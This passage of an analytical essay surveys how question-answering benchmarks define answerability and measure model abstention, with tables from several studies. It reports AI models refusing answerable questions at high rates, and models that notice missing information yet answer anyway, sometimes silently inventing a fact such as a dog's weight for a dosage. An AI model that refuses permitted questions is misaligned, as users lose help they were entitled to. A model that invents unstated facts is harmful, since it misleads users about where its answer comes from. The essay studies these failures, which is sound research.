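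This is a strong argument for admitting the steps we need to work out what a text means. It is a much weaker argument for admitting guesses that go beyond the meaning, such as that the men in the hills are farmers. Hobbs and colleagues say that a more specific assumption is more informative but less likely to be correct. If a report mentions only a fluid, they would usually assume no more than that, but if it also mentions that the lube-oil alarm sounded, they would conclude that the fluid is oil.

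### If no ordinary defeater is left open

A compromise is to count a defeasible answer if the text leaves open no *ordinary* defeater. By this I mean a circumstance common enough that a sensible reader would want to exclude it before relying on the answer. The rule gives reasonable verdicts in several cases:

| Text | Question | Ordinary defeater left open | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drinking glass fell. | Did it break? | It landed on something soft. | Not answered |
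| The drinking glass fell. Maria went to get a broom. | Did it break? | None | Yes |
| Disengaged compressor after lube-oil alarm. | Did the alarm sound? | None | Yes |
| The trial is expected to start on December 16. | Did it start that day? | The court postponed it. | Not answered |
| A flight timetable with no entry for 3 pm | Is there a scheduled flight at 3 pm? | None | No |

The timetable resembles an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where readers infer that no flight is scheduled because a database doesn't list one. The inference is defeasible, since a note could say the list is incomplete, but timetables would be useless if readers couldn't make such inferences. Under the rule, we can also count it as given that Ali lives in France once the text mentions his train journey, if we consider a Texan tourist on that train unusual enough.

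Annotators could apply the rule by borrowing Rudinger and colleagues' method. One person would write the most ordinary weakener she could think of, and another would judge whether it was common enough to matter. This would be easier than judging directly whether an inference is justified, and they could see from the weakener why a question had failed.

However, the rule fails for the million-ticket raffle. "John lost" would count as an answer, because the only obvious information that would overturn it is that his ticket won, which is far from ordinary. Calling a win ordinary because somebody wins every raffle would make the rule too strict. Newspapers regularly misprint something too, so misprints would also be ordinary, and we could hardly accept any answer from a newspaper.

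Pollock's idea of collective defeat suggests a better repair. We could reject an answer if it belongs to a set of conclusions that are equally well supported but can't all be true. This excludes "John lost", because the same reasoning applies to every ticket, including the winning one. It keeps a newspaper's report that Mary won, because that report doesn't belong to such a set.

A second failure is harder to repair. Suppose a text reports that a parcel left the depot on Monday by next-day delivery, and the question is whether it arrived on Tuesday. The van could have broken down, the driver could have gone to the wrong address, or the label could have come off. If there are ten independent mishaps like these, each with a 1 per cent chance, an annotator who considers them one at a time may dismiss each as too rare. But the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10 per cent.

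She could instead ask how often anything goes wrong, but then she needs the kind of probability threshold that the rule was meant to replace. Looking for ordinary defeaters is therefore more useful for finding weak answers than for defining when a text is sufficient. A system could reply that the parcel was due on Tuesday and that the text doesn't report whether it arrived.

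## Whose background knowledge may be used?

Two readers can agree about how strong an inference must be and still disagree about whether a text answers a question, because one of them knows something the other doesn't. Anyone can guess that a dropped glass broke, but only people who know the American calendar can connect June 14 with Flag Day. Korman and colleagues therefore make their final definition depend on who is reading. A text entails a hypothesis *relative to a group G* if members of G, rather than people in general, would typically be justified in inferring the hypothesis from the text.

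### Chemists and New Zealanders

In one of their examples, the text is "Ferrous sulfate heptahydrate is green" and the hypothesis is "FeSO₄·7H₂O is green". The name and the formula refer to the same compound. A chemist who searches a research database for the formula would want to find this sentence. Someone who knows no chemistry and wants to know whether FeSO₄·7H₂O is green couldn't get the answer from it, because she couldn't tell that it was about the same substance.

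The other text is "Phil Rudd is from Tauranga", and the hypothesis is that he is from New Zealand. Tauranga is one of New Zealand's largest cities, so a reader who searched the *New Zealand Herald* would take the text as confirming the hypothesis. But most people elsewhere have never heard of it.

No single verdict suits everyone in either case. If the sentence about ferrous sulfate always counts as an answer, a search system will give the non-chemist a result she can't use, but if it never counts, the system will withhold it from the chemist. A definition that refers to humans in general rules out both texts as answers, since most humans know neither the formula nor the city. If the definition specifies a group, the text about Rudd answers the question for New Zealanders but not for most other people.

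This also affects datasets, because annotators without training in chemistry would reject a pair that chemists accept. Korman and colleagues think researchers can adapt without much trouble by changing which background facts the software may use. They mention a theorem prover that took its geographical facts from the CIA's factbook.

However, the definition doesn't limit which group can be chosen. The date of Flag Day is background knowledge for people who know it, and one could count many texts as answering many questions by choosing a group that knows the missing fact. It therefore seems best to choose the group based on who will use the system, before looking at the questions.

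Both examples also assume that the system shows its user a sentence from the text. An AI model usually writes a reply instead, and the reply can supply what the user doesn't know. The model could tell the non-chemist that FeSO₄·7H₂O is the formula for ferrous sulfate heptahydrate, which the text describes as green. She can follow that without knowing any chemistry, though she has to trust the model about the formula.

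### When legal experts judge lay people's questions

Companies write privacy policies for the public, but the policies have legal effect, so the people who ask about them are not the people best able to interpret them. Ravichander, Black and colleagues (2019), in *Question Answering for Privacy Policies*, collected 1,750 questions about the policies of 35 mobile apps. Crowd workers in the United States saw each app's name, description and screenshots, but not its policy, and wrote questions for an imaginary privacy assistant. Seven people with legal training then marked the sentences in the policy that were relevant to each question, or declined to answer. At least three of the seven judged each of the 400 questions in the test set.

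Ravichander and colleagues used experts to interpret the policies, but set aside the background knowledge and legal expertise that an adviser could add. For example, an expert might know of a law that entitles users to have their data deleted, but a policy that doesn't mention deletion would still not answer a question about it.

In a random sample of 100 test questions, the experts agreed on 74. This was a fairly generous measure, since two experts disagreed only if the sentences they marked had no overlap, and it took more than one dissenter from the majority for a question to count. When Ravichander and colleagues compared the exact sentences, the experts' choices matched with an F1 score of 69 out of 100. (F1 combines the share of one person's choices that another person also made with the share of the other's choices that the first one made.)

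The experts disagreed most often about what the asker meant, which accounted for 11 of the 26 remaining questions. "Who can contact me through the app", for instance, could be about the app's features or about what the company does with personal data, and legal training doesn't help much in deciding which. The experts interpreted the policy differently in only three cases. In four they relied on different evidence about whether the company did something, and in two some of them accepted a partial answer. One of those two questions was who is allowed to use an app. Most of the experts declined to answer, but the others marked a sentence that excluded children under 13.

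The last six cases included differences of personal opinion. One user asked whether the company used her DNA information "in any way other than what is specified". Some experts accepted the policy's standard promise to follow the practices it described, and others did not. So experts with similar training can differ over how strong the support must be. The published data probably understate such differences, because Ravichander and colleagues removed cases where only a minority of experts declined to answer.

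The experts also sorted 573 unanswerable questions by cause. Ravichander and colleagues give the results in stages, as percentages of percentages, which work out roughly as follows:

| Why the policy doesn't answer the question | Share of the 573 |
|---|---|
| It concerns privacy but is outside the scope of a policy ("has Viber had any privacy breaches in the past?") | 32% |
| Other policies would be expected to answer it, but this one doesn't | 31% |
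| It has nothing to do with privacy ("will the app consume much space?") | 16% |
| It is vague or ambiguous | 15% |
| It is incomprehensible | 4% |
| It is reasonable, but policies generally don't discuss the subject | 1% |

Experience with other policies matters most for the second row. A lay reader can see that a policy doesn't mention how long the company keeps her data, but she may not know that policies usually do. An expert can tell her that the omission is unusual, which may be more useful than just telling her the question is "unanswerable".

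The first and third rows, almost half of the total, are different. Someone who follows the news might well know whether Viber has had a breach, and a language model might have that information too. The question can't be answered from the policy, but that doesn't mean an assistant should be unable to answer it.

### When authors judge questions about their own papers

*PeerQA* (Baumgärtner, Briscoe and Gurevych, 2025) used questions that reviewers who knew the subject well had asked while assessing scientific papers, mostly on machine learning and language processing. Each paper's authors later highlighted relevant passages in the final version, wrote an answer in their own words, or flagged the question as unanswerable because the paper had too little information. They flagged 112 of the 579 questions, which came from 208 papers. A question could be unanswerable, for example, if an author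 had answered the reviewer in correspondence but never added the answer to the paper.

An author knows her paper better than anyone, but she also knows a lot that isn't in it. One question was whether north-facing slopes in part of a study area affected how much sun the glaciers there absorbed. The highlighted passage says the model of the glaciers neglects shading, which may be important. The author replied that the model doesn't include the effect, then added that the north-facing slopes of the Elwha headwaters may have mattered for real glaciers in the past. The passage supports her first statement but doesn't mention those slopes.

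Baumgärtner and colleagues acknowledge that some authors' answers about their own papers go beyond what the papers say. They examined the 80 lowest-scoring answers that GPT-3.5 gave when it had only the highlighted passages. In ten cases the passages did not contain enough to support the author's answer, in nine answering required more context from the paper, and in six the passages only implied the answer. Another 35 of the model's answers were correct, but the automatic scoring had wrongly rated them low.

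They also tested whether models could tell which questions a paper answered. The models had to reply "No Answer" if the text they received didn't answer the question. The table shows how often each model attempted answerable questions, declined unanswerable ones, and attempted answerable ones when it had only the author's highlighted passages.

| Model | Attempted answerable questions (full paper) | Declined unanswerable questions (full paper) | Attempted answerable questions (highlighted passages only) |
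|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97% | 6% | 89% |
| Command-R | 75% | 40% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 67% | 45% |
| Llama 3 8B (longer-context version) | 38% | 77% | 40% |
| GPT-3.5 | 25% | 83% | 49% |

Mistral tried to answer almost every question, and GPT-3.5 declined most questions of both kinds. GPT-4o, the strongest model tested, did better at declining but still declined nearly half of the questions that the authors considered answerable.

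The last column suggests that model error doesn't explain all of this. GPT-4o replied "No Answer" to 55 per cent of the answerable questions even when it had exactly the passages that the authors had chosen. Some of these replies must be mistakes. But the authors had instructions to highlight text *relevant* to the answer, and the test counted any question with highlighted text as answerable, whether or not that text fully answered it. An author who remembers the experiment may find a passage clear when a reviewer would still have to ask what it meant. Each question had only one set of answers, so we can't measure how often a second author, or a reviewer, would have agreed.

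For a tool that helps reviewers, the relevant group under the definition by Korman and colleagues would be reviewers, not authors. The authors' labels could still be useful, because authors know best where to look in their paper. But a reviewer should then check whether the passages are enough to answer the question. Similarly, a legal expert can find the right clause in a privacy policy, and a lay person can check whether an explanation of it answers her question.

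### When the reader is a language model

A language model does not obviously belong to any group of readers. Its training may have covered the formula for ferrous sulfate heptahydrate, the location of Tauranga and the history of Viber's security breaches, but not the terms of a small company's warranty. Joren and colleagues found that such background knowledge makes a large difference to how often models are right. When the automatic rater had judged the text insufficient, three leading models of 2024 (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) still answered correctly 35 to 62 per cent of the time. Gemma 2 27B, a smaller model, was right on only 7 to 38 per cent of such questions, depending on the dataset.

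They looked through these correct answers and found eight kinds of explanation, which have different implications for the label "insufficient":

| Why the model may have been right | Example | Is "insufficient" the right label? |
|---|---|---|
| The question has a yes-or-no answer | Is there a total eclipse in the United States this year? | Yes |
| There are only a few possible answers | Which of two bands has more members? | Yes |
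| The model guessed what an ambiguous question meant | Who is the spouse of a cast member from *King of the Mountain*? | Yes, unless conditional answers count |
| The model knew the whole answer from training | Any well-known fact | Yes |
| The model knew a fact missing from the text | Which role did the star of *Claudine's Return* play in *Married... with Children*? | It depends on whose knowledge counts |
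| The model inferred a missing connection | Is *Mickey's Safari in Letterland* part of the Mickey Mouse series? | Probably not, for most readers |
| The model carried out many steps | How many cyclists won all three events in one year? | It depends on how much work a reader may do |
| The rater or the judge of the answer made a mistake | – | Not if the rater was wrong about the text |

A lucky guess is not a reason to change the label. A model with no information about eclipses can answer about half of all two-choice questions about them correctly by guessing at random, without any help from the text. Knowledge of the whole answer is not a reason to change the label either, because of NIST's condition on background knowledge.

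The *Claudine's Return* question is harder. The text lists the actresses in the film but not their roles in the television series. A fan of the series could supply the role, just as a New Zealander could supply the country Tauranga is in. The fan still needs the text to learn who was in the film, so NIST's condition doesn't exclude the answer. Whether the text is sufficient therefore depends only on whether a fan's knowledge counts.

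It isn't clear how much each explanation contributes. Joren and colleagues think that knowledge from training mostly accounts for the result, and GPT-4o did answer 48 per cent of the questions in the HotpotQA dataset without any text. But when they removed the questions that models could answer without a text, the models still gave many correct answers. In those cases the text probably helped, or the model was lucky.

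The rater's mistakes seem to be a smaller factor. Its published error rates on the 115 questions with human labels imply that about four of the 53 texts it rated insufficient were sufficient. If that rate held elsewhere, such mistakes could explain only a small part of the 35 to 62 per cent.

The result depends heavily on the questions. Joren and colleagues chose those same 115 questions to be hard and to depend on the text. Where people had judged the text insufficient, GPT-4o was right only 23 per cent of the time, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 10 per cent. The figure of 35 to 62 per cent therefore shows what models could do with fairly well-known facts, and we shouldn't expect it to hold for a company's internal documents.

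Results for newer models support this. The *VELD-QA* dataset (2026) contains questions that need visual evidence from long documents. Models answered them from either three retrieved pages or exactly the right pages. The Claude models and GPT-6 Astra scored only 2 to 4 percentage points lower with the retrieved pages when these included every page they needed, but 35 to 39 points lower when one was missing. These models know far more than those of 2024, but that knowledge evidently couldn't make up for a missing page.

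Newer models also use their own knowledge unless told not to. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, gave two small models questions in three parts, with reference material that often covered only some of the parts. One question was whether a visa applicant has to pay a health surcharge, whether healthcare is then free, and whether the family is covered. Claude Haiku 4.5 made a claim on 71 per cent of the parts the material didn't cover, and Llama 3.1 8B on 90 per cent. When Mohammadi added a sentence telling them to answer only from the material and to say so if it didn't cover a part, the rates fell to 0 and 6 per cent.

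The pilot had only 30 cases, but the change is too large to be due to chance. It suggests that many of the original replies followed a different rule about background knowledge, not that the assistant couldn't see what was missing. The original prompt described the assistant as an adviser and included some reference material, but didn't tell it to use only that material. A human adviser with the same instructions might also have used what she knew.

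### Should a model's own knowledge count?

Joren and colleagues give both answers in the same paper. They say a model should ideally answer if the text is enough when combined with what the model already knows. But their definition can exclude specialised knowledge, and their rater doesn't check what any particular model knows. A model that has the missing knowledge can therefore follow their recommendation by answering a question they have labelled "insufficient".

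The best reason to count a model's own knowledge is that a user usually wants the answer, wherever it comes from. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) therefore count a question as unanswerable only if neither the retrieved documents nor the model's training could supply the answer. Their test questions are about the video game *Minecraft*. The 700 answerable ones rely on wiki pages as they stood on 31 March 2025, and the 300 unanswerable ones are about features the wiki documented later, such as copper horse armour.

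When Thakur and colleagues tried a prompt that limited models to the retrieved text, the models declined many answerable questions. In 9 per cent of the answerable cases, the search had failed to find the passage the question was based on, so only a model that could use its training had a chance of answering.

But this approach ties the labels to particular models. Thakur and colleagues had to consider when each model's training data ended. They also tested whether models could already answer the unanswerable questions without any documents. The question of how much protection copper horse armour gives, for example, will probably no longer be unanswerable for a model trained in 2027. The researchers designed the test so that they can regenerate it with a later date, which solves the practical problem but makes scores from different versions harder to compare.

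The Tauranga example shows how the labels could depend on a model's background knowledge. The text answers whether Phil Rudd is from New Zealand only if that knowledge includes where Tauranga is. But if it already includes where Rudd is from, the text no longer counts as the source of the answer under NIST's condition. As models' background knowledge grows, the same question can become answerable from the same text and then stop being answerable from it.

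Excluding the model's own knowledge gives every model the same labels, but it can penalise good answers. Mohammadi counts an added claim as unsupported even when it is true, so a model is penalised for correctly telling a student that she may work part-time if the material doesn't mention it. The reason for the penalty is that immigration rules change, and she can't tell from the reply which sentences came from the material and which came from training data that may be years old. It still seems harsh if all she wants is the right answer.

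Much of this dispute goes away if we score two things separately: whether an answer is true, and whether the text supports it. All four combinations occur among the examples so far:

| | The text supports it | The text doesn't support it |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | There are Algerians in France, from a text that places them in Paris. | *Carousel* is a 1945 musical, from a text that doesn't give the year. |
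| **False, or probably false** | The 404 error got its code from a room at CERN, from a text that repeats the story. | Copper horse armour gives 8 armour points, which Llama 3.3 70B replied without any documents. (The wiki gives 4.) |

A score for truth alone counts the answer about *Carousel* as a success and the one about CERN as a failure. A score for support alone does the opposite. The two scores measure different abilities, and neither is wrong. Someone planning a theatre season cares whether the year is right, while an editor checking a summary against its source needs to know that the source doesn't give it.

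Scoring support still requires deciding what background knowledge to allow, since the answer about Algerians depends on knowing where Paris is. The definition by Korman and colleagues is useful here if the group is the people who will read the answers and stays the same for every model. A test for chemists could list the names and formulas that annotators may treat as known. An answer that relied on knowledge outside the list could still get credit for being true, but not for being supported by the text.

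A model can also make the distinction in its reply, as in "The text doesn't give the year *Carousel* opened, but as far as I know it was 1945." The user then gets the fact and learns not to cite the text for it. Under the rules Mohammadi used, this reply would still count as an unsupported claim, because hedging a claim doesn't cancel it. That is reasonable when the hedge only makes a guess sound modest. But a reply that correctly gives the source of its information doesn't mislead anyone about the text, so a test of support should probably accept it.

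## How the definition changes the verdict on models that answer too readily

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. Developers train many of them by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each problem several times, and training makes it more likely to repeat the steps that led to a right answer. Since every problem has an answer, training never rewards the model for pointing out that a fact is missing. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, worry that such a model will also answer confidently when users leave out information it needs.

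A test of whether a model answers too readily needs a rule about what the model may add to the text. If a text says that Ali lives in Paris, a model that concludes he is in France is answering too readily under a rule that excludes background knowledge, but reading normally under a rule that allows it.

### AbstentionBench and newer tests

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions and tests 20 models from 2024 and early 2025. Some of the questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise or depend on opinion. Others leave out information needed for an answer. In one example, a vet has prescribed a dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give the dog without mentioning its weight.

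The table shows average results for four pairs of models, each before and after a stage of training.

| Model | Correct on answerable questions | Abstained on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| After reasoning training (DeepSeek R1 Distill) | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| After reasoning training (s1.1) | 80% | 43% |
| Tülu 3 70B, before reinforcement learning | 79% | 67% |
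| After reinforcement learning | 79% | 66% |
| Tülu 3 8B, before reinforcement learning | 74% | 53% |
| After reinforcement learning | 75% | 51% |

Abstention fell by 20 and 28 percentage points in the first two pairs, giving the average drop of 24 that Kirichenko and colleagues report. But the developers trained those two reasoning models to imitate other models' written reasoning instead of using reinforcement learning directly. The Tülu pairs isolate reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and abstention fell by only 1 or 2 points in them. AbstentionBench is therefore better evidence against reasoning training in general than against reinforcement learning.

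More reasoning did not help either. When Kirichenko and colleagues raised s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, the model solved more maths and science problems, but it was no better, and sometimes worse, at abstaining. Changing the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

The benchmark has no single rule about background knowledge, because most of its labels come from the original datasets. Kirichenko and colleagues left out Natural Questions because models could answer many of its questions without the text, so in that case they let a model's own knowledge count. But they included questions about computer science papers that are "unanswerable" only because the paper doesn't answer them, so a model that gave an answer it knew from elsewhere would lose credit. For their own maths items, they deleted everything before the final question, and a word problem reduced to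 "How many slices are left?" is unanswerable under any of the four positions.

Later results vary too much to sum up in one rate. Qwen 2.5 32B had the highest average abstention in AbstentionBench, at 71 per cent. In *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026), which describes an entry in a question-answering contest, the same model gave "I don't know" responses to only 24 per cent of 97 unanswerable questions, compared with 79 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5. Underspecified questions were the hardest category for every model.

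*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) reports how often eight recent models abstained on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, first with the correct option present and then with a wrong one in its place. With the correct option present, abstention ranged from zero for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63 per cent for ChatGPT Astra. Replacing it raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average, and the rise was statistically significant only for Astra (11.1 points) and Claude Fable 5.1 (10.8). A high abstention rate can therefore come mostly from general caution rather than from detecting that the right answer is missing.

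### Six instructions compared

Some of this variation must come from the instructions. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) tested both people and models, and gave the two groups different rules. The table compares the wording of those rules with that of four other studies.

| Source | Key words | Closest position |
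|---|---|---|
| Tsvilodub and colleagues, to people | "given your knowledge and the provided context" | What a reasonable reader would conclude |
| Tsvilodub and colleagues, to models | "if the information is sufficient" | One definite answer |
| *What Makes a Good Query?*, to a model that labels questions | "commonly-known information (not speculation)" | What a reasonable reader would conclude, but stricter about guesses |
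| Gu and colleagues, definition | "a unique valid answer" | One definite answer |
| Tong and colleagues, definition | "needed for a unique answer" | One definite answer |
| Kirichenko and colleagues, to models in one experiment | "insufficient evidence to definitively provide an answer" | One definite answer |

None of these adopts the commitment rule, though the *DecomposeRL* prompt comes close. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) treats sufficiency as a matter of degree, since it estimates the probability that the model should abstain and applies a cut-off.

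The first instruction lets participants use whatever they know, so one from Ohio and one from Leeds could both follow it and still reach opposite verdicts on the Paulsons question.

*What Makes a Good Query?* contains two versions of its rule. The prompt allows widely known facts, but an appendix describes an answerable question as one with "a single or small set of verifiable answers" in the supplied context or dataset. The appendix version is stricter about background knowledge but looser than the single-answer condition, because it allows a small set of answers.

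The choice of definition could change that study's main finding about answerability. GPT-4o labelled about 93 per cent of the questions answerable. After adjusting for the questions' other features, the answerable questions had about a third of the odds of the unanswerable ones of falling into a riskier category for false answers. If the rule had required a supporting text, "Who wrote The Road?" would have counted as unanswerable whenever no text came with it. Models seldom get such questions wrong, so moving them into the unanswerable group would probably have shrunk the difference between the two groups.

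### Do people do better?

Tsvilodub and colleagues recruited 126 people online and analysed the answers of the 83 who passed an attention check. The researchers chose 24 questions, half school maths problems and half common-sense questions from AbstentionBench. Half of each kind were unanswerable. After seeing an example of each type, every participant judged six questions as "Answerable" or "Not definitively answerable". They then typed an answer or explained what was missing, and could earn a small bonus for being right.

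People recognised unanswerable questions more often than chance, though less reliably than answerable ones, and spent about the same time on both. Reasoning models from six families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, abstained less reliably than people and wrote at least as much on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. Versions of the same models without reasoning training did better at abstaining than at answering.

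The comparison with people is not entirely fair to the models. People chose between two labels, whereas the models had to write a reply, which another model then judged. The models were also given 1,000 questions, while people were given only 24, which the researchers had selected partly for sounding natural. Only the people were allowed to use their own knowledge.

People and models also seem to make different mistakes. A person asked "Who is the prime minister?" might name her own country's. Models more often estimated a missing number, such as how many students a campus has, and calculated from it. That estimate is a bad guess under any rule. Naming the prime minister is a better guess, because people who don't name a country usually mean their own, and the instruction told participants to use what they knew. Counting both simply as failures to abstain hides this difference.

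### Noticing a gap and answering anyway

A model may answer a question despite missing information because it fails to detect the problem, or because it detects the problem and answers anyway. Gu and colleagues distinguished these cases by having a language model check each reasoning trace for signs that the answering model had detected missing or ambiguous information. They then checked whether the final reply abstained.

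They tried three remedies. The first was a prompt that told the model to check first whether it had everything it needed. The second was reinforcement learning that rewarded both correct answers and correct abstentions. The third, "Judge-Then-Solve", trained the model to write "answerable" or "unanswerable" before attempting a solution, and to stop if it wrote "unanswerable".

| Model and remedy | Noticed the gap | Abstained | Attempted answerable questions |
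|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 14B, no remedy | 45% | 19% | 100% |
| Prompt | 57% | 53% | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning | 65% | 53% | 99% |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 89% | 89% | 92% |
| Qwen3 30B, no remedy | 53% | 21% | 100% |
| Prompt | 73% | 66% | 99% |
| Reinforcement learning | 69% | 64% | 99% |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 73% | 72% | 95% |

Without a remedy, both models answered more than half of the questions in which they had detected a gap. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) had already reported similar behavior in reasoning models, which detected internally that a problem was unsolvable but didn't abstain.

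The prompt alone tripled Qwen's abstention and barely hurt its performance on answerable questions. Much of the failure to abstain therefore seems to come from what the models treat as their task, which an instruction can change. Judge-Then-Solve makes the model stop after a verdict of "unanswerable", so, as expected, it nearly closed the gap between noticing a problem and abstaining. But Qwen still missed the problem in more than a quarter of the questions, no better than with the prompt.

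Judge-Then-Solve also made the models decline 5 to 8 per cent of the answerable questions. Qwen answered 93.4 per cent correctly, compared with 94.0 per cent with the prompt, while its wrong answers fell from 4.8 to 1.3 per cent. Many of the answerable questions it declined may therefore be ones it would otherwise have got wrong.

Answering after noticing a gap can be reasonable. A careful reader may notice that a text doesn't say which Paris Ali lives in, decide that the writer must mean the French city, and answer "France". Gu and colleagues' measure would record this as detecting a gap without abstaining, while Korman and colleagues would call it a justified inference. If a maths problem is missing a number, the reader can't infer it this way, so answering is wrong under either rule.

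### Rewarding a model for stopping

Tsvilodub and colleagues found that models needed at most about the first quarter of their reasoning on unanswerable questions to identify what was missing. They designed a reward to discourage the rest:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the reply is right, 0 if not) − 0.5 × (n − k) / n

Here n is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and k is the position of the first one that mentions missing information. If a model first mentions missing information in sentence 5 and correctly abstains after sentence 20, its reward is 1 − 0.5 × 15/20, or about 0.63. If it abstains after sentence 6, the reward rises to about 0.92.

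They trained three models with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion on a set of questions, about 60 per cent of which were unanswerable. Abstention on new unanswerable questions rose by 15 to 18 percentage points on average (the abstract and the results section give different figures). Accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 points, and the reasoning became 44 per cent shorter. A simple length penalty lowered accuracy by 9 points. Rewarding only correct replies also improved abstention and lowered accuracy by just 2 points, but it didn't shorten the reasoning much. The unanswerable questions in the training data may therefore have mattered more for abstention than the reward for stopping.

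That reward suits school maths better than ordinary prose, because once a model has noticed that a maths problem lacks a number, there is usually nothing more to find. In Ali's case, a model that read on might use the train journey to Marseille to work out which Paris he lives in. The reward would penalise it for the reasoning that makes the question answerable.

### Asking, giving a formula or abstaining

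Tong and colleagues object that "I don't know" is often less helpful than it could be. They sort replies to questions with a missing premise into five kinds and reward each differently. The table applies their scheme to invented replies to the question about the dog.

| Kind of reply | Example | Reward in training | Score in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invents the fact silently | Give her 100 mg. | −1.0 | 0 |
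| States an assumption | Assuming she weighs 20 kg, give her 100 mg. | −0.3 | 25 |
| Abstains | There isn't enough information to say. | 0.3 | 50 |
| Gives a formula | Give her 5 mg for each kilogram she weighs. | 0.6 | 75 |
| Asks | How much does she weigh? | 1.0 | 100 |

To make 120,000 training problems, they mapped how the conditions of a solved problem lead to its answer, removed or altered one condition, and rewrote the problem so that it still read naturally. They tested models on 274 other problems, which three people had checked.

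Qwen3-8B scored 8.7 out of 100 after reinforcement learning on answerable problems alone, 48.7 after learning to say "I don't know", and 51.7 with the new rewards. The 14-billion-parameter version scored 5.3, 49.4 and 57.2. GPT-5, without any of this training, scored 20.1. On ordinary school maths, Qwen3-8B was 91.5 per cent accurate with the new rewards, compared with 93.9 per cent after training on answerable problems alone.

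These scores are less impressive than they look, because every test problem lacks a premise. A model that always replied that there wasn't enough information would score 50. However, Tong and colleagues show that formulas and questions gradually replaced some of the plain abstentions during training.

Their results are mixed on the original worry about reinforcement learning. The two Qwen models scored 22.8 and 29.2 before answer-only training, and lost most of those points during it. But they had first been trained on Tong and colleagues' synthetic data, and may have been forgetting what they learned from it. A Llama model without that earlier training improved slightly, from 3.3 to 6.2.

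Adding one sentence to the prompt also made a large difference. On another set of unanswerable maths problems, the answer-only version of Qwen3-8B scored 8.8. When the researchers told it to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know, it did so correctly 74 per cent of the time, slightly more often than before the reinforcement learning. This suggests that the training changed the model's default behaviour more than its ability to recognise a missing premise.

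The definition of what counts as given still matters for some of these problems. One defines [n], "for any positive integer n less than 10", as the sum of n's factors, and asks for 11. Tong and colleagues count it as unanswerable because 11 is outside the stated range. A reader who assumes that the definition of [n] also works for larger numbers would get [11] = 12 and then [12] = 28. That assumption probably matches the original problem, but the text doesn't support it.

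Another problem describes a ten-question contest in which correct answers add points and wrong answers subtract them, but it omits the point values. Olivia answered every question and scored 29, and the question is how many she got right. In the original version, a right answer earned 5 points and a wrong one lost 2, so she got 7 right. A model could produce that number from memory, but no reasonable reader could infer it from the text.

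### Answering a different question

A model that fills a gap can also be seen as answering a different question from the one the user asked. *Answering the Wrong Question* (Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to decide when a model should abstain. The model first reasons about the user's question, then uses only that reasoning to reconstruct the question it seems to have been answering. The system compares the two questions with three automatic tests and abstains if at least two show a difference.

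If a model assumed that the dog weighed 20 kg, for example, the reconstructed question might be how much prednisone to give a 20 kg dog. The extra detail would reveal the assumption, however confident the model was in its answer.

They tested the method with four models on nine datasets against five other ways of deciding when to abstain. It made the most accurate decisions in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and dataset. With the largest model, gpt-oss-120b, its average accuracy was 76 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for the best alternative.

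These figures are limited evidence about missing information, because only three of the nine datasets contain unanswerable questions and the measure counts abstention as correct whenever the model would have answered wrongly. A model that would get a hard maths problem wrong should therefore abstain by this measure, even if the problem includes all the information needed to solve it.

Comparing the user's question with the model's reconstruction also depends on a rule about background knowledge. If the user asks what country Ali lives in and the model reconstructs "What country is Paris, France, in?", the difference doesn't matter under a lenient rule, because the model has only taken "Paris" in its usual sense, but a strict rule would count it as a change to the question.

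### A worked example

Suppose a test has 100 questions. The text strictly entails the answers to 60 of them, and another 25 can be answered with common knowledge or a plausible inference. The last 15 are unanswerable under either definition.

Model A answers 90 questions: all 60 in the first group, all 25 in the second and 5 in the third. The over-answering rate is the share of unanswerable questions that a model answers. Under the strict rule, 40 questions are unanswerable and A answers 30 of them, a rate of 75 per cent. Under the lenient rule, 15 are unanswerable and A answers 5, a rate of 33 per cent. A does not wrongly abstain on any question under either rule.

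But knowing that a model answers 90 questions isn't enough to work out its lenient rate. Model B also answers 90, but it answers 15 from the second group and all 15 from the third. Model C answers only the first 60.

| | Over-answering, strict | Wrongful abstention, strict | Over-answering, lenient | Wrongful abstention, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (60 + 25 + 5) | 30/40 = 75% | 0/60 = 0% | 5/15 = 33% | 0/85 = 0% |
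| Model B (60 + 15 + 15) | 30/40 = 75% | 0/60 = 0% | 15/15 = 100% | 10/85 = 12% |
| Model C (60 + 0 + 0) | 0/40 = 0% | 0/60 = 0% | 0/15 = 0% | 25/85 = 29% |

Under the strict rule, C is perfect and A and B are equally bad. Under the lenient rule, A makes 5 mistakes in total, while B and C make 25 each. The strict rate can't distinguish A, which mostly makes reasonable inferences, from B, which answers every question that a normal reader couldn't answer from the text and declines ten that a normal reader could.

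A benchmark could avoid this by labelling the three groups separately and reporting how often a model answers in each. The Stanford annotators similarly kept "likely" separate from "yes".

Real systems face a trade-off between answering unanswerable questions and declining answerable ones. *Knowing When Not to Answer* reports that a Qwen model, at the most cautious of several cut-offs, abstained on 89 per cent of unanswerable questions but also on 73 per cent of answerable ones. At the least cautious, the rates were 78 and 48 per cent. Judging the model only on over-answering would favour the most cautious cut-off, even though it made the model decline far more questions it should have answered.

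### When a conditional answer helps

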